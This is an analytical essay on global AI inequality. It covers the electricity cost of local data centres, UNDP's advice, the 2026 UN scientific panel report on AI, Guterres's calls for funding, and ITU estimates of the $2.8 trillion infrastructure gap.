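Local data centres may compete with villages for electricity. A 10-megawatt data centre running all year uses about 88 million kilowatt-hours, enough to give 240,000 homes one kilowatt-hour a day. Where power is scarce, that is a lot to give up for computing the country could rent from abroad. But a large customer that pays its bills can help a power company finance a new plant, so the conflict depends on who builds the data centres and power plants, and when.

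Schellekens asks readers to pay more attention to inequality between countries, so it is surprising that nearly all the indicators on the slides are about inequality within them. They include waiting times, appeals, dropout rates and results for different groups. A government could meet every target on these indicators while its country fell further behind Singapore. They are still worth collecting, especially since Rahwan and Muthukrishna want evaluations to measure what AI changes rather than how widely officials have installed it.

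Only a small part of the advice deals directly with the gap between countries, including shared regional tools, help from countries with more capacity, and cooperation on open models. The rest is worthwhile mostly because it would help poor countries do better than they otherwise would. But better preparation alone did not close the gap in the IMF's simulations, and UNDP's advice to richer countries could raise their gains too.

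### The UN's follow-up and the money

In 2025 the UN General Assembly set up a panel of 40 experts whose role is "scientific rather than regulatory", according to UN India's *AI explained*. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) released its preliminary report on 1 July 2026. The panel warned that countries would not share AI's benefits fairly unless governments invested in infrastructure, people, governance and international cooperation, as Media Rights Agenda's *UN Scientific Panel Warns AI Benefits Will Depend on Governance* reports. UNDP makes a very similar argument, but that doesn't show it influenced the panel.

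The panel put more emphasis on concentration. Two countries have roughly 90% of the computing power behind the leading AI systems, according to The Next Web's *UN’s first global AI science panel warns the window to govern* (2026). The News International's *UN issues stark warning as rapid AI growth may worsen global inequality* (2026) lists local data centres and training among the panel's suggestions, and quotes its finding that AI "leaves most languages behind". Building data centres in many more countries would spread computing power, but it would raise the same cost and electricity problems as UNDP's plan.

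The United Nations said the panel's findings were meant for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a meeting of governments in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. The UN's secretary-general, António Guterres, promised "every nation at the same table". This gives poorer countries a voice in making rules, which they lack when a few governments and companies decide among themselves, but it doesn't pay for electricity or teachers.

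On funding, Guterres has so far mostly made appeals. Guterres (2026) called for a global AI fund at a summit in New Delhi in February. At the launch of the panel's report, he said proposals to help countries build capacity would come "soon", according to the United Nations (2026). Neither commits any government to pay. Later in July, he warned in Shanghai that AI could widen global inequality without international cooperation, as Global Issues' *Guterres* (2026) reported.

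UNDP's AI Sprint supports more than 60 projects in over 40 countries, including national strategies, training for officials and work on local languages. Rahwan and Muthukrishna's standard for success is whether clinics, schools and ministries work better afterwards, so the number of projects is weak evidence of it.

In October 2026, Tomas Lamanauskas, deputy head of the International Telecommunication Union, warned that the AI divide could become an "opportunity divide". He estimated that closing the gap in digital infrastructure would cost $2.8 trillion by 2030, according to the Dominican Republic Post's *AI’s ‘opportunity divide’ could deepen global inequality, UN official warns* (2026), a reprint of an Al Jazeera story. Africa and Latin America together have only 3.3% of the world's data-centre capacity, and AI translation tools cover 7% of African languages.

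If the $2.8 trillion all went to connecting the 2.2 billion people still offline, it would come to almost $1,300 each. Even spread over five years, it would be $560 billion a year, more than twice rich countries' total development aid. Phone companies and other private investors would have to provide most of it, and they will build first where customers can pay. A global fund would do the most to narrow the gap if it paid to connect the places they leave out.
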